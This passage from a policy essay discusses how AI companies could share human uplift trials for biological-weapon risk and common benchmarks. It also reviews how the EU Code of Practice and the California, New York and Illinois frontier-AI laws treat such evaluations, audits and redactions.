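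This is a good reason to use several methods on each model, but not to use a different method for each one. Suppose that each of three tests misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. If a dangerous model is given all three tests, the chance that they all miss it is 2.7% (0.3³). If three dangerous models are given only one test each, the chance that at least one is missed is about 66% (1 − 0.7³), and an attacker needs only one. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends basing decisions about thresholds on several evaluations and sources of evidence. A common set of tests, with room for each company to add its own, would keep most of the benefits of variety.

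Companies could also share a trial instead of each running one. This would require fewer participants, because every model could be compared with the same control group. Comparing five models takes ten arms in separate trials but only six in a shared trial. With 77 people per arm, roughly enough to detect a fivefold increase from a 5% success rate, the total falls from 770 people to 462.

Researchers would have to assign each participant to one model for the results to be useful to every company. Participants in Active Site's trial could switch between models, so each developer can learn less from it about its own product. Results also become outdated as companies release new models, and a company that didn't take part can't assume that they apply to its model. Each company has an incentive to let others pay, so sharing works best when several companies commit in advance to a schedule and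 a budget.

The current variety also makes it harder to predict uplift from benchmark scores, for which Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression of the form:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a model's score on a benchmark, and each β is that benchmark's weight, estimated from past trials. With five benchmarks, researchers would need well over five comparable trials to estimate the weights reliably. Vaccaro and colleagues criticize existing studies for small samples, missing control conditions and incompatible methods. A few trials on a common task would therefore help researchers judge later models, as well as the ones tested, from cheaper evidence such as benchmark scores.

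The strongest argument for letting practices vary is the need for secrecy. A detailed account of what a model helped someone do could guide an attacker, and even a list of the steps where it failed could help. But a company can publish overall results and show the hazardous details only to vetted reviewers, such as a regulator or auditor. The need for secrecy can therefore justify differences in what the public sees, but it doesn't explain why a company would skip the test.

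### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an uplift trial. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must carry out evaluations that are at least state of the art for the relevant risk. The code lists human uplift studies among its examples, along with question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and other methods. Signing is voluntary, and a signatory can comply without running an uplift trial.

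The code also asks for evaluations to be reproducible and valid outside the test. A company that relied only on multiple-choice questions would have trouble showing that its results predict what a novice could do, so regulators have some basis for asking about evidence from tests with people. The code expects companies to use qualified independent evaluators unless they have shown that the model is comparably safe or can't find such evaluators after reasonable efforts. It mentions bug bounties as one way to monitor a model after release.

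Three US states have passed laws requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators when they release a new frontier model. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties starting a year later.

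None of the three laws requires an uplift trial, sets a maximum jailbreak success rate or makes companies run a bounty. The Illinois law requires companies to describe how they assess and reduce risk, but they choose their own tests and thresholds. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) overstates the law by describing it as forcing companies to prove that their most powerful systems are safe before release.

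The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk includes something close to uplift. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by providing expert-level help with a biological or other weapon of mass destruction. It excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Answers from rival chatbots therefore don't count toward the baseline, which avoids one version of the "shifting goalpost". But the exclusion depends on whether similar information is already public, and a trial measures how much a model improves what people can do. A model can help someone greatly by organizing public facts.

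Illinois also requires annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls this the most significant difference from the California and New York laws. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the Act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't tie the auditor's payment to the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company published under the Act.

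An audit could catch a company that failed to run an uplift trial it had promised, but not necessarily one that never promised a trial. The audits may therefore make existing commitments more reliable while giving companies a reason to promise less. Frameworks must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If developers agreed on a common trial or a minimum test of jailbreak resistance, companies would have to explain how they took it into account, even though the Act mentions neither.

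The Act also lets companies redact published documents to protect public safety, national security, trade secrets or cybersecurity, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. Readers would at least know that a hazardous result existed, which they often can't tell from a system card today. The required summaries must also be machine-readable, which would make it easier to compare companies if they reported similar measurements.

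Illinois's Act bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. This could discourage a company from announcing "no material uplift" after a trial too small to detect it. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and penalties are limited to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum penalty for a first violation is about half the cost of the Active Site trial.

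The Illinois law only partly addresses the weakest-model problem because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A smaller company could release a capable model without having to publish a risk assessment or hire an auditor. For an open-weight model, an audit after release would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

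A federal proposal could delay the audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the proposal, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would override state AI laws for three years. If Congress passed it in 2027 and it covered the Illinois Act, the first audits might not begin until 2030.
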